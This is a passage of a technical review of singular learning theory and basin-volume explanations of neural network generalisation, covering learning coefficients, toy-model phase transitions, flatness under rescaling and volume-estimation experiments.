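Murfet raised a related point in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He warned against reading the formula as evidence of a preference for solutions that dominate large regions of parameter space, because a region's prior volume affects only the constant term. The coefficient λ measures a finer-scale property, the number of extra bits needed to refine a setting that is already nearly right. This is correct, but it also means that prior volume could matter more than λ at ordinary sample sizes.

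In the same post, Skalse also objected that the theory relies on infinite data. Murfet replied that the validity of the asymptotics is "an empirical question". He said that he and his colleagues had been pleasantly surprised by how well the formula worked at fairly small sample sizes, but that they did not yet know whether it gives useful insight at the scale of large language models. He was referring to an experiment with a network of 18 parameters.

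### A test with 18 parameters

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The network is trained to compress its inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. "Superposition" means storing more features than there are dimensions.

In the main experiment, six inputs pass through two hidden units. The output is

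f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Only one input is active at a time, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. When input i is active, output j receives a signal proportional to the dot product of arrows i and j. If the angle between them is 90° or more, this signal is zero or negative and the ReLU removes it (provided the bias is not positive), so the two inputs do not interfere.

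Four arrows at right angles can therefore represent four inputs perfectly, but the other two inputs are lost. Five arrows in a regular pentagon are only 72° apart, so neighbours interfere, and negative biases of −0.28 suppress part of the interference. Six arrows in a hexagon interfere more and need biases of −0.62, but they represent every input to some degree. Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the population loss, where its gradient is zero.

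They also calculated several local learning coefficients (LLCs) exactly. For the 6-gon, the only change that leaves the loss the same is a rotation of the whole figure. The other 17 of the 18 parameter directions change the loss, and the LLC is half that number, 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow is unused. As long as its bias is negative enough, the arrow's two coordinates and the bias can vary without affecting the output. This removes three more directions and gives an LLC of 7. A variant called the 5⁺-gon has a positive sixth bias, which must equal 1/12 while the sixth arrow has length zero, so those three directions affect the loss again.

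| Solution | LLC | Loss | Constant from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector, which is what a standard normal prior contributes. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so it lies further from the origin, where the prior density is lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood in general, and assume the prior makes the leading contribution.

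With these numbers, the 5-gon and the 6-gon have equal free energy when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes up to 1,000, using the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard Markov chain method. At each size they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each. They then classified every sample by the number of arrows at the corners of the figure and the number of positive biases. The majority of the samples switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

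Without the constant, the formula predicts a switch at about 445 examples, well outside the observed range. A switch between 600 and 700 requires a constant between about 2.7 and 4.6 nats, so the estimate from the prior alone was right to within two nats. Some of what that estimate leaves out is small. There are 120 ways to arrange six labelled arrows in a hexagon, up to rotation, and 144 ways to arrange five of them in a pentagon, which shifts the balance by only 0.2 nats. But an estimate that is accurate for a model with 18 parameters may still be poor for a network with millions.

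The paper's probability model has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the losses in the table omit it. Including it would halve the loss difference and put the predicted switch near 1,300. The formula therefore matches the experiment only if the sampler also omitted the ½.

The test works only over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Below 400 examples, the posterior spreads out, samples often lie far from any known critical point, and the classification becomes unreliable, so Chen and colleagues warn against reading anything into the match there. For much larger datasets, the sampler fails. At 4,000 examples, most chains started in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and only one of them moved from there to the 6-gon. Results from smaller versions of the network agreed with the theory. With four inputs, the 4-gon reconstructs all the inputs and dominated at every dataset size. With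 five inputs, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon.

### What SGD did in the same network

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-input network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs close to a 4-gon to make transitions easier to observe, and saw them in a minority of the 30 random seeds. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. In both sets, the loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the critical points they had already classified. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

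So training and the posterior visit the same kinds of solutions, and both move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. They compared free energy curves for the transitions they had seen. Most were consistent with the hypothesis, but two, both between variants of the 4-gon at very low n, were inconclusive. They had to estimate the learning coefficients for several of these solutions, and the estimator gave negative values for the most degenerate ones at its standard settings.

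The converse of the hypothesis is false in this network. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the clearest event in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never observed it during training. The SGD runs used 1,000 examples. By their formula, the 6-gon has about 1,700 times as much posterior weight as the 5-gon at that sample size, so a prediction based on the posterior would have been wrong about where these runs end up. They suggest that the switch may be possible but very unlikely at any single step, for example because a high barrier separates the two solutions.

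The staircases are also weaker evidence for a Bayesian explanation than they look. Researchers had already analysed gradient descent's equations of motion in deep linear networks and found, without mentioning a posterior, that it moves from simple to complex solutions.

### Singularities that are only approximate

The learning coefficient is defined by a limit, so it depends on how the loss behaves at arbitrarily small tolerances. The loss may behave quite differently at the tolerances a finite dataset can resolve.

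In the linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, for example, λ is 3/2 if the true function is zero and 2 if the true matrix has rank one. If the true matrix has rank one but multiplies its input by only 0.001, λ is still 2. But with noise of variance 1, the zero function has an excess loss of only 0.0000005, so it takes about two million examples to distinguish it from the true function. With much less data than that, the posterior behaves as if λ were 3/2.

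Vaintrob's second objection is that many degeneracies in real networks are only approximate. Watanabe's theorem applies to the exact population loss, and almost any small perturbation of a singular loss removes the interesting degeneracies, leaving only those guaranteed by the architecture, such as rescaling. A network might implement a neat algorithm only approximately, for instance by using a sum of sigmoids to approximate a polynomial. In that case, the singularities of the neat algorithm do not determine the true λ, however small the error.

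This is not a serious problem in practice if there is a wide gap between large and small effects. In the example above, we can use 3/2 for datasets well below two million examples and 2 for datasets well above. Vaintrob's stronger argument is that real weight matrices have no such gap. He considers approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two thinner matrices, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. The free energy then depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components. He reports that the bulk of them roughly follow a power law, with the i-th singular value proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5.

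If α = 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. With noise of variance 1, as before, a dataset resolves a component of size s when n is well above 1/s². Treating the first 100 components as present and the rest as zero would therefore require n to be far above 39.8 and far below 40.1, which is impossible. The same is true of any other cut-off in the bulk. As n grows, more components can be resolved, one after another, and the effective exponent keeps rising. According to Vaintrob, the singular approximation here gets even the power law for the free energy wrong. This is his most damaging example, though he omits most of the derivation and treats a single layer with the rest of the network frozen.

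His other example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. He cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many similar parts, which agrees with experiments approximating Bayesian learning. In this account, each neuron's weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the network gets approximately correct answers because many random contributions average out. To a first approximation, every neuron then adds the same amount to the free energy, an amount that comes from an integral over the distribution rather than from any single singularity. The exact theory can behave very differently, as in the network with squared activations, where λ stops growing once there are enough neurons. Vaintrob says that, in an idealised setting, the mean-field prediction holds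 until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

He still praises several measurements made in the name of singular learning theory, including his own work with Nina Panickssery on estimating λ for modular addition. He thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, such as heat capacity, that make sense for any Bayesian learner, and that their success does not confirm the expansion around a singularity. On this reading, an estimated λ is an effective exponent at one scale and may change with n.

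### Losses with kinks

A ReLU network's loss is not analytic in general, and Skalse argues with a two-parameter example that this could matter. His loss, min(|x|, |y|), is zero along both axes and most singular at the origin, where they cross. A random walk on this loss visits the neighbourhood of the origin more often than that of any other single point, but it spends most of its time elsewhere.

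When both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings with loss at most ε form a cross with arms of width 2ε. As ε shrinks, the share of the cross's area that lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates tends to 10%. The low-loss settings therefore do not concentrate at the origin, however much data there is.

For the analytic loss x²y², which has the same set of minima, the region near the origin does come to dominate, but extremely slowly, because its advantage grows only logarithmically with n. At a tolerance of 1/n, the same small square holds 18% of the near-optimal area for n = 10,000 and 55% for n = 10⁸. Reaching 95% would take about 10⁷⁹ examples. The area concentrates faster at crossings with a strictly lower exponent. For example, x²y²(x+y)² has three lines of minima that meet at the origin, where the LLC is 1/3, compared with 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. The share of the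 area outside any fixed neighbourhood of the origin then falls roughly like n^(−1/6), or tenfold for every million-fold increase in data. It is therefore doubtful for smooth networks too that the posterior concentrates on a few highly singular points, at least in low-dimensional examples like these.

Skalse doesn't regard non-analyticity as a serious problem on its own, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. A common choice is softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which differs from ReLU by at most log 2/β. With β = 1,000, the difference is below 0.0007, and detecting it for a single neuron with a readout weight of 1 takes at least four million examples. The theorem therefore applies to a network that is practically indistinguishable from the original, but the limit it describes may begin only when the dataset is large enough to distinguish softplus from ReLU. This is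 why Skalse thinks kinks and infinite data cause a problem together when neither would alone.

Another option is to study ReLU networks directly, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* does for three-layer networks. Chen and colleagues' loss also has kinks. It is not analytic at the 4-gons, but it is analytic near the 5-gon and the 6-gon, so the kinks don't affect their main comparison.

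### What classical theory says about unlimited data

Another reason Skalse finds the limit uninteresting is that, in his view, classical learning theory already explains generalisation when data are unlimited. The relevant theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If a learner picks the function with the lowest training error from a class with VC dimension D, a number of examples proportional to D/ε² is enough to bring that function's true error within ε of the lowest in the class, with high probability. For any finite D, the error therefore approaches the lowest in the class as the data grow, whatever the architecture.

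This guarantee requires too much data to explain what networks do in practice. A network that can give arbitrary labels to the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 has a VC dimension of at least 60,000. With ε = 0.1, the theorem then requires on the order of six million examples, ignoring constants. A commenter objected on similar grounds to Skalse's statement that the classical account is "fully adequate", and Skalse clarified that he meant only the case where there is enough data to outweigh the learner's inductive bias.

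Watanabe's result gives information that the classical theorem does not, although Skalse expects theorems about the infinite-data limit to be weaker versions of classical results. The classical theorem gives an upper bound that depends only on the class of functions, while λ/n is the actual leading term of a Bayesian learner's error and also depends on the true function. Two problems with the same network can therefore have different learning curves, even though a bound based on D is the same for both. But this is an advantage only if λ/n is accurate at the sample sizes of interest, so the objection still depends on how large the neglected terms are.

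### Larger networks

The direct test is to sample the posterior at many dataset sizes and see where it switches, but this is hard to repeat at scale. Chen and colleagues' sampler got stuck with only 18 parameters and 4,000 examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026) still cited their paper as the verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and called the connection to the stages of SGD training conjectural.

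Later experiments with larger networks have mostly looked for the same trade-off in training runs. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y) generated from a hidden list of eight coefficients, called a task, and the network had to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each run drew its tasks from a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768, except for one run with no limit on the number of tasks.

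A network can solve this by memorising the training tasks and averaging over those that fit the sequence so far, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. It can also use ridge regression, which works equally well on new tasks but has a slightly higher loss than memorisation on the training tasks. When the training set contained an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved towards memorisation, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes over training, and they estimated LLCs to support the claim that ridge regression is the simpler solution.

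The free energy formula fits this story qualitatively. As the number of tasks grows, the two methods' predictions become closer, and the smaller difference in loss delays the switch. In the opening example, halving the difference from 0.001 to 0.0005 moves the switch from 117,000 examples to about 248,000. But Carroll and colleagues followed training steps instead of varying n in a posterior. Their experiment therefore shows the order of events that the formula would suggest, but does not test whether the formula gets the sample sizes right.

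*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tried to link free energy quantitatively to training time. Under Arrhenius's law, a chemical reaction slows exponentially as its energy barrier rises. By analogy, the difference in free energy between two solutions might predict how long training takes to move from one to the other. The evidence was mixed in both modular addition and the toy model of superposition. This may be because Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference in their energies does not determine. The paper leaves developing a method for estimating such barriers to future work.

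## Basin volume and how it differs from the learning coefficient

People who explain generalisation by volume often say that good solutions lie in "large basins". The phrase has at least three meanings, and a basin can be large in one sense and small in another.

### Three meanings of basin volume

The local volume of a solution is the size of the neighbourhood around it in which the loss, or the network's behaviour, stays within a fixed tolerance. We can measure this size as Lebesgue volume, which extends length and area to many dimensions and counts every part of parameter space equally, or as the probability that a random draw from a prior, usually the distribution of starting weights, lands in the neighbourhood.

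The volume hypothesis is about the total volume of all the parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise. These settings may be scattered, so one solution's local volume is a poor guide to the total. For example, a thousand separate solutions of volume 1 have more total volume than a single solution of volume 100. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that a training run that ends at a small minimum therefore does not refute the volume hypothesis if there are many minima like it.

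A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given training procedure ends at that solution. It can change with the optimiser and the learning rate, whereas the other two volumes depend only on the loss and the chosen measure.

Gradient descent can reach a solution with a small local volume more often than one with a large local volume, as a loss with one parameter shows. The loss is |w − 3| up to w = 6, falls linearly to zero at w = 7, stays at zero until w = 9, and then rises with slope 3. If local volume is the width of the region around a solution where the loss is below 0.1, the sharp solution at 3 has a volume of 0.2 and the flat one has a volume of 2.07, about ten times as much. But if training starts at a uniformly random point between 0 and 10, gradient descent with small steps ends at the sharp solution 60% of the time, because it goes there from every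 starting point below 6.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, express the probability that training ends in a region as the region's prior probability multiplied by the average factor by which training has raised the density there. For the flat solution this is 0.207 × 1.94 = 0.4, and for the sharp one it is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. One of their versions of the volume hypothesis is that, between two regions with low training loss, the ratio of the volumes matters more than the ratio of the density factors. It fails in this example because the flat solution's volume is 10 times larger, but the sharp solution's density factor is 15 times larger. In large networks, volumes can differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, so only a very large density ratio could outweigh the difference.

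Density ratios can be very large too, even within a single bowl. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by exp(−ht) over time t. At t = 1, starting points equally spread out in all directions are about 8,100 times more spread out along a direction of curvature 1 than along one of curvature 10. In a Bayesian posterior, the ratio would be only about 3.2. Partly for this reason, Scherlis and Belrose think the strong volume hypothesis, their name for the claim that training draws solutions from the posterior, is probably false. They find it more realistic that volume governs the choice between basins, while the optimiser determines where in a basin training ends.

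Earlier work on volume switched between meanings of "basin" without justifying the switch. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) define a basin as the points near a minimum with loss below 0.1, a definition they say they chose because its volume is easy to compute. They then say that training succeeds because a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum. Their measurements do not show this, and they list how to identify attraction basins as an open question.

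### The volume at one tolerance and the exponent

On a plot of log V(ε) against log ε, the height of the curve at a given tolerance ε represents the local volume, and the slope as ε goes to zero is the learning coefficient λ (leaving aside the logarithmic correction from the multiplicity). One solution can therefore have both a larger local volume at a given tolerance and a larger learning coefficient than another.

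Take two solutions a and b with

V_a = ε and V_b = 10⁴·ε²

in arbitrary units, for tolerances up to 0.01. Their learning coefficients are 1 and 2.

| Tolerance ε | V_a | V_b | Larger volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1 | b, by a factor of 100 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | neither |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | a, by a factor of 100 |

Solution a has the lower learning coefficient, but b has more room at every tolerance above 10⁻⁴.

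Ege Erdil, who has recast the theory for a finite set of parameter settings, doubts that the exponent adds anything useful. In his view, the Boltzmann factor exp(−nK), which multiplies the prior, already accounts for the geometry, because a degenerate solution has more near-optimal neighbours, all of which contribute to the sum. He accepts that the most singular points dominate in the limit of infinite data, but he doesn't see what new predictions this makes about networks. He also notes that people have moved to coarser floating-point numbers without making generalisation worse, which would be surprising if generalisation depended on the loss at arbitrarily fine scales.

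Murfet distinguishes λ, which he describes as measuring the bits needed for refinement, from the prior volume of a whole region. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse replied that he also thinks of λ as a local quantity, though still as a kind of flatness.

In the example, if the two solutions fit the data equally well and we ignore sampling noise, summing the Boltzmann factor gives a posterior weight of 1/n to a and 2×10⁴/n² to b. With 2,000 examples b has ten times the weight of a, with 20,000 they tie, and with 200,000 a has ten times the weight of b. Erdil is right that the sum gives the correct answer at every sample size without using λ.

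Murfet's description is also accurate. Halving the tolerance adds one bit for a and two bits for b, however small the tolerance is. Solution b has an advantage of 6.6 bits at ε = 0.01 but loses one bit of it with every halving, so a must eventually have the advantage. The exponent alone doesn't determine when this happens, because that also depends on the constant.

Murfet and Erdil also mean different things by volume. Murfet means the prior probability of a whole region around a solution, including settings that fit badly. Adding a plateau of settings with an excess loss of 0.5 to b's region could double that volume, but with 2,000 examples the plateau's Boltzmann factor is exp(−1000), so the posterior hardly changes. Erdil's sum depends on the volume of settings whose excess loss is at most about 1/n. The size of the whole region can therefore be irrelevant, as Murfet says, even if the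 volume of near-optimal settings determines which solution has more posterior probability.

The exponent makes it possible to extrapolate. The volumes of a and b are the same at ε = 10⁻⁴, so they aren't enough to predict what happens with more data. Predicting the factor of 100 at 10⁻⁶ requires both the volumes and the slopes. Adding up the slope over a range of tolerances also gives the difference in volume. A commenter on Skalse's post made the related claim that Skalse's own measure of complexity, which counts the parameter settings that give a function, is close to the definition of λ or to a finite-scale approximation of it.

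### Flatness and rescaling

Researchers were measuring flatness long before they estimated volumes. The usual argument for flatness is that a flat minimum tolerates small errors in the weights, so the weights need only a coarse description, and a network with a short description should overfit less. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that three definitions of flatness cannot, as they stand, explain generalisation in ReLU networks. The first measures sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second uses the largest increase in loss within a small ball around the minimum. The third is the Lebesgue volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its lowest value.

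We can see why in a network with one ReLU neuron and no bias, f(x) = a·max(0, ux). Suppose the true function is max(0, x) and the inputs are scaled so that the average of max(0, x)² is 1. For positive u, the excess loss is ½(au − 1)². Every setting with au = 1 computes the true function, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is a² + u². This is 2 at u = 1, a = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10, a = 0.1, although the two settings give the same function and so generalise equally well. The ball definition has the same problem. A move of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.011 from the first setting, but from the second it can set a to 0 and raise the loss by 0.5.

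Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent copies with arbitrarily large Hessians. So if one of these minima generalises well, there is also a sharp minimum that generalises equally well.

The volume definition fails in the opposite way. In the one-neuron network, the settings with loss at most ε form a strip along the curve au = 1. The strip narrows like 1/u as u grows, too slowly for its total area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is also infinite at every minimum where both layers have some nonzero weight, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

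A Gaussian prior makes the volume finite because it gives little probability to large weights. The low-loss strip then has a definite total probability, which is the same for both settings because they lie in the same strip. The probability of a small neighbourhood around a setting, however, depends on the setting. With a standard normal prior, the density at (1, 1) is about 10²¹ times the density at (10, 0.1).

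The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both settings, since each has one flat direction and one in which the loss rises quadratically.

Dinh and colleagues also considered changes of coordinates, which relabel a network's parameters, whereas rescaling the weights moves to another point in the same space. Suppose K(w) = w² and we write w = 10η. In terms of η, the loss is 100η², so the second derivative rises from 2 to 200 and the Lebesgue volume at each tolerance shrinks tenfold. The prior probability stays the same if we convert the prior density to the new coordinate. The exponent is still 1/2, even with a new prior, as long as its density is positive at zero.

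| Quantity | Moving to a rescaled copy | Changing coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian sharpness | changes | changes |
| Lebesgue volume of the connected low-loss region | same, but infinite in ReLU networks | changes |
| Prior probability of that region | same | same if we convert the prior |
| Learning coefficient λ | same | same |

The table applies to coordinate changes that are smooth in both directions. The change w = η³ is not, because its inverse has infinite slope at zero. The loss becomes η⁶, and a new uniform prior on η gives λ = 1/6. If we instead convert the old prior to η, its density vanishes at η = 0 at the rate that keeps λ at 1/2.

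So λ survives more changes than any other quantity in the table, because it discards all constant factors.

Some researchers think Dinh and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that the inconsistencies come from leaving out the metric, the rule for measuring distances in parameter space. If we include the metric and transform it along with the coordinates, flatness no longer depends on the choice of coordinates. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly objects that the 2017 paper compared two parameterisations in one common space instead of measuring flatness in each one's own space. Both replies are reasonable for changes of coordinates, but they don't help with the two settings of the one-neuron network, which lie in the same space under the same metric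 and still have different Hessians.

Other researchers tried to repair the measures, for instance in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the general problem remained unsolved, because rescaling individual neurons can still change several measures designed to be scale-invariant.

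### Estimating a local volume

Nobody can calculate the volume of a region in millions of dimensions on a grid. Huang and colleagues instead measured how far the region extends in random directions. From a trained network, they picked a direction at random, moved along it until the training loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance r. If r were the same in every direction, the region would be a ball. Since it varies, they averaged rⁿ over 3,000 directions:

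V = ω_n · average of rⁿ,

where n is the number of parameters and ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

This formula gives the volume of a star domain, which contains every point reachable from the solution in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. It leaves out low-loss settings if the straight line to them crosses the cutoff. In the one-neuron network, the low-loss strip has infinite area, but the star domain around (1, 1) has finite area because the strip curves. The curve also changes the exponent. Near (1, 1), the strip's area shrinks like ε^(1/2), while the star domain's area shrinks like ε^(3/4).

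Huang and colleagues produced bad solutions for comparison by "poisoning" the training, which meant adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on extra examples. The resulting networks fitted the real training data but did badly on new data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a normally trained image network (a ResNet-18) reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one reached 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. The estimated volumes around the good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the bad ones.

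A difference in volume this large can come from a small difference in radius. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used on another dataset, CIFAR-10, had 269,722 parameters. In that many dimensions, a radius 9% larger in every direction gives a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. Systematic errors of a few per cent in r would therefore change the estimated volume by thousands of orders of magnitude.

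The average itself also has a large systematic error, because rⁿ depends so strongly on r that a few rare directions can contain nearly all the volume. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the surface to about 1.41. Since 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁴⁸, a typical sample is too small by some 350 orders of magnitude. The samples scatter by only about ten orders of magnitude, so even the best of 3,000 directions would be too small by more than 300 orders of magnitude.

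In practice the estimator gives values that are too low, although it is formally unbiased, because the rare, enormous samples that would raise the average to the true volume are never drawn. Scherlis and Belrose explain that a typical squared distance is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-axes, while the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger.

To fix this, they sample flat directions more often and correct for the oversampling. They multiply each random direction by a preconditioner, a matrix with determinant 1 that stretches the flat directions and compresses the steep ones. They record the resulting vector's length s, rescale the vector to length 1, measure the distance r along it, and compute (r/s)ⁿ. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal preconditioner stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor, so every sample gives exactly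 10⁵⁰⁰.

Real neighbourhoods are not ellipsoids. Computing the full Hessian of a large network is also impractical, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate its diagonal using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already computes. In a network with 4,810 parameters, this approximation worked about as well as the diagonal itself. Surprisingly, preconditioning with the full Hessian gave hardly any improvement over no preconditioning.

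Researchers can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because large overestimates are extremely unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating by at least m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so a larger estimate is almost certainly better. The estimate is still a lower bound, and a comparison between two networks could be wrong if the method underestimates one volume by more than the other.

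Scherlis and Belrose also replaced Lebesgue volume with the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, because moving the weights in some directions never reaches the cutoff. In their handwritten-digits data, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect and can grow without limit. They also mostly replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the original and shifted networks, averaged over a set of inputs. A setting of the weights with equally low loss but different predictions lies outside this neighbourhood.

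Rescaling changes the volume estimates, though less than it changes the Hessian. It maps straight lines to straight lines, so it turns the star domain around one copy into the star domain around the other. For a neuron with two inputs and a bias, multiplying the three incoming parameters by 10 and dividing the readout weight by 10 multiplies the Lebesgue volume by 100. The volume stays the same only when equally many parameters grow and shrink, as in the one-neuron network. This may be why Fan and colleagues find star-domain volume more robust than other flatness measures. They give an example in which it is identical for two rescaled copies.

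### Local volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw from its initialization distribution has about a 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) chance of giving a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one, measured by KL divergence. The denominator is a one followed by 360 million zeros.

The negative logarithm of such a probability is a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the neighbourhood to someone who already knows the starting distribution. Here it is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than an ordinary file uses when it stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Either much of this length comes from weights that have moved far into the tails of the starting distribution, or the estimate of the volume is still far too low. Scherlis and Belrose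 say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

They also compared normal and poisoned versions of ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with and without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when they measured KL divergence only on clean training images, on which the two networks behave alike. They hope volume estimates could eventually help detect backdoors or other hidden behaviour.

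Local volume tended to fall during training. For Pythia, it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, as Scherlis and Belrose expected of a network that keeps learning and so needs a longer description. The poisoned image network had a larger volume than the normal one for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply.

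These results fit the idea that overfitting takes up extra information, but a poisoned network also has to fit additional examples, which alone could shrink the neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues tested what happens when the additional examples have correct labels, using the loss version of the estimator with a cutoff of 0.1 and 500 directions. On 60 examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks trained on only those examples had larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, but reached only 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7%. Adding examples therefore shrank the volume whether their labels were correct or wrong, although performance improved with correct labels and worsened with wrong ones. Wrong labels also shrank the volume more than the same number of correct ones. Local volume therefore seems to measure how much a network has had to fit, which helps on new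 data only if what it fitted is correct.

Fan and colleagues saw the same thing within single training runs on modular addition. When they trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 500, the training loss hardly changed, the volume shrank steadily, and test accuracy rose sharply. Selecting whichever of two low-loss solutions had the larger basin volume would have favoured the earlier network, which generalised worse.

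Scherlis and Belrose describe their quantity as a relative of the LLC. They aim to estimate the volume itself, at any tolerance, rather than the rate at which it shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero. They also want to compare largely unrelated neighbourhoods, such as those of a good and a bad network. Because KL divergence is always zero at the network itself, they can use it to study a network far from any minimum of the loss, where LLC estimates need an extra term to keep the sampler nearby. Their method needs relatively few samples, while LLC estimates rely on long runs of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. They suggest that a series of SGLD runs at different settings could give a slower but more accurate volume estimate, which would show how far off their own estimates are.

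One of Scherlis and Belrose's results seems to conflict with singular learning theory. When they varied the cutoff ε, the estimated basin volume for Pythia fell roughly like ε^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters, as it would for a bowl with no flat directions. LLC measurements on other networks have given exponents well below that upper limit. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that KL divergence is less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian prior hides the flat directions.

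The sampling method could produce the same slope by itself. In a network with 100 parameters and loss w₁², 99 directions are completely flat. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each parameter, the true volume below a loss cutoff ε is ε^(1/2). But a random direction nearly always has some component along w₁, so it reaches the cutoff at a distance r proportional to √ε. Each sampled r¹⁰⁰ then falls like ε⁵⁰, and so does their average, unless one of the directions is flat enough to reach the edge of the prior first. A measured slope of n/2, which is 50 here, is therefore compatible with a true exponent of 1/2.

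## Experiments on whether volume decides which solution is found

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without measuring the volume of any particular solution. They repeatedly draw a network's parameters at random and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. This samples each region of solutions in proportion to its volume under the chosen prior. If volume decides which solution training finds, these networks should do about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. The architecture and data are the same, so if the SGD networks do better, the optimiser must be responsible for the difference. If the random networks do well above chance but worse than the SGD networks, volume would explain only part of the generalisation.

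The main difficulty is the number of random tries needed to fit the training examples. A function that labelled its inputs by tossing a coin would fit 16 examples from two classes once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 examples by chance would take about 10³⁰ tries. The number of tries also grows exponentially with the number of examples for random neural networks, although they don't label inputs by coin toss.

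### Comparing SGD with a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, got round this cost by not sampling parameters at all. They also asked for more than equal accuracy: they compared how often SGD and random sampling find each individual function. (Joar Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, is one of the authors.)

They used two-class classification tasks and treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same label to every example in a test set. With 100 test examples, this definition allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points, stopped each one after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. A function's frequency estimates the size of its basin of attraction.

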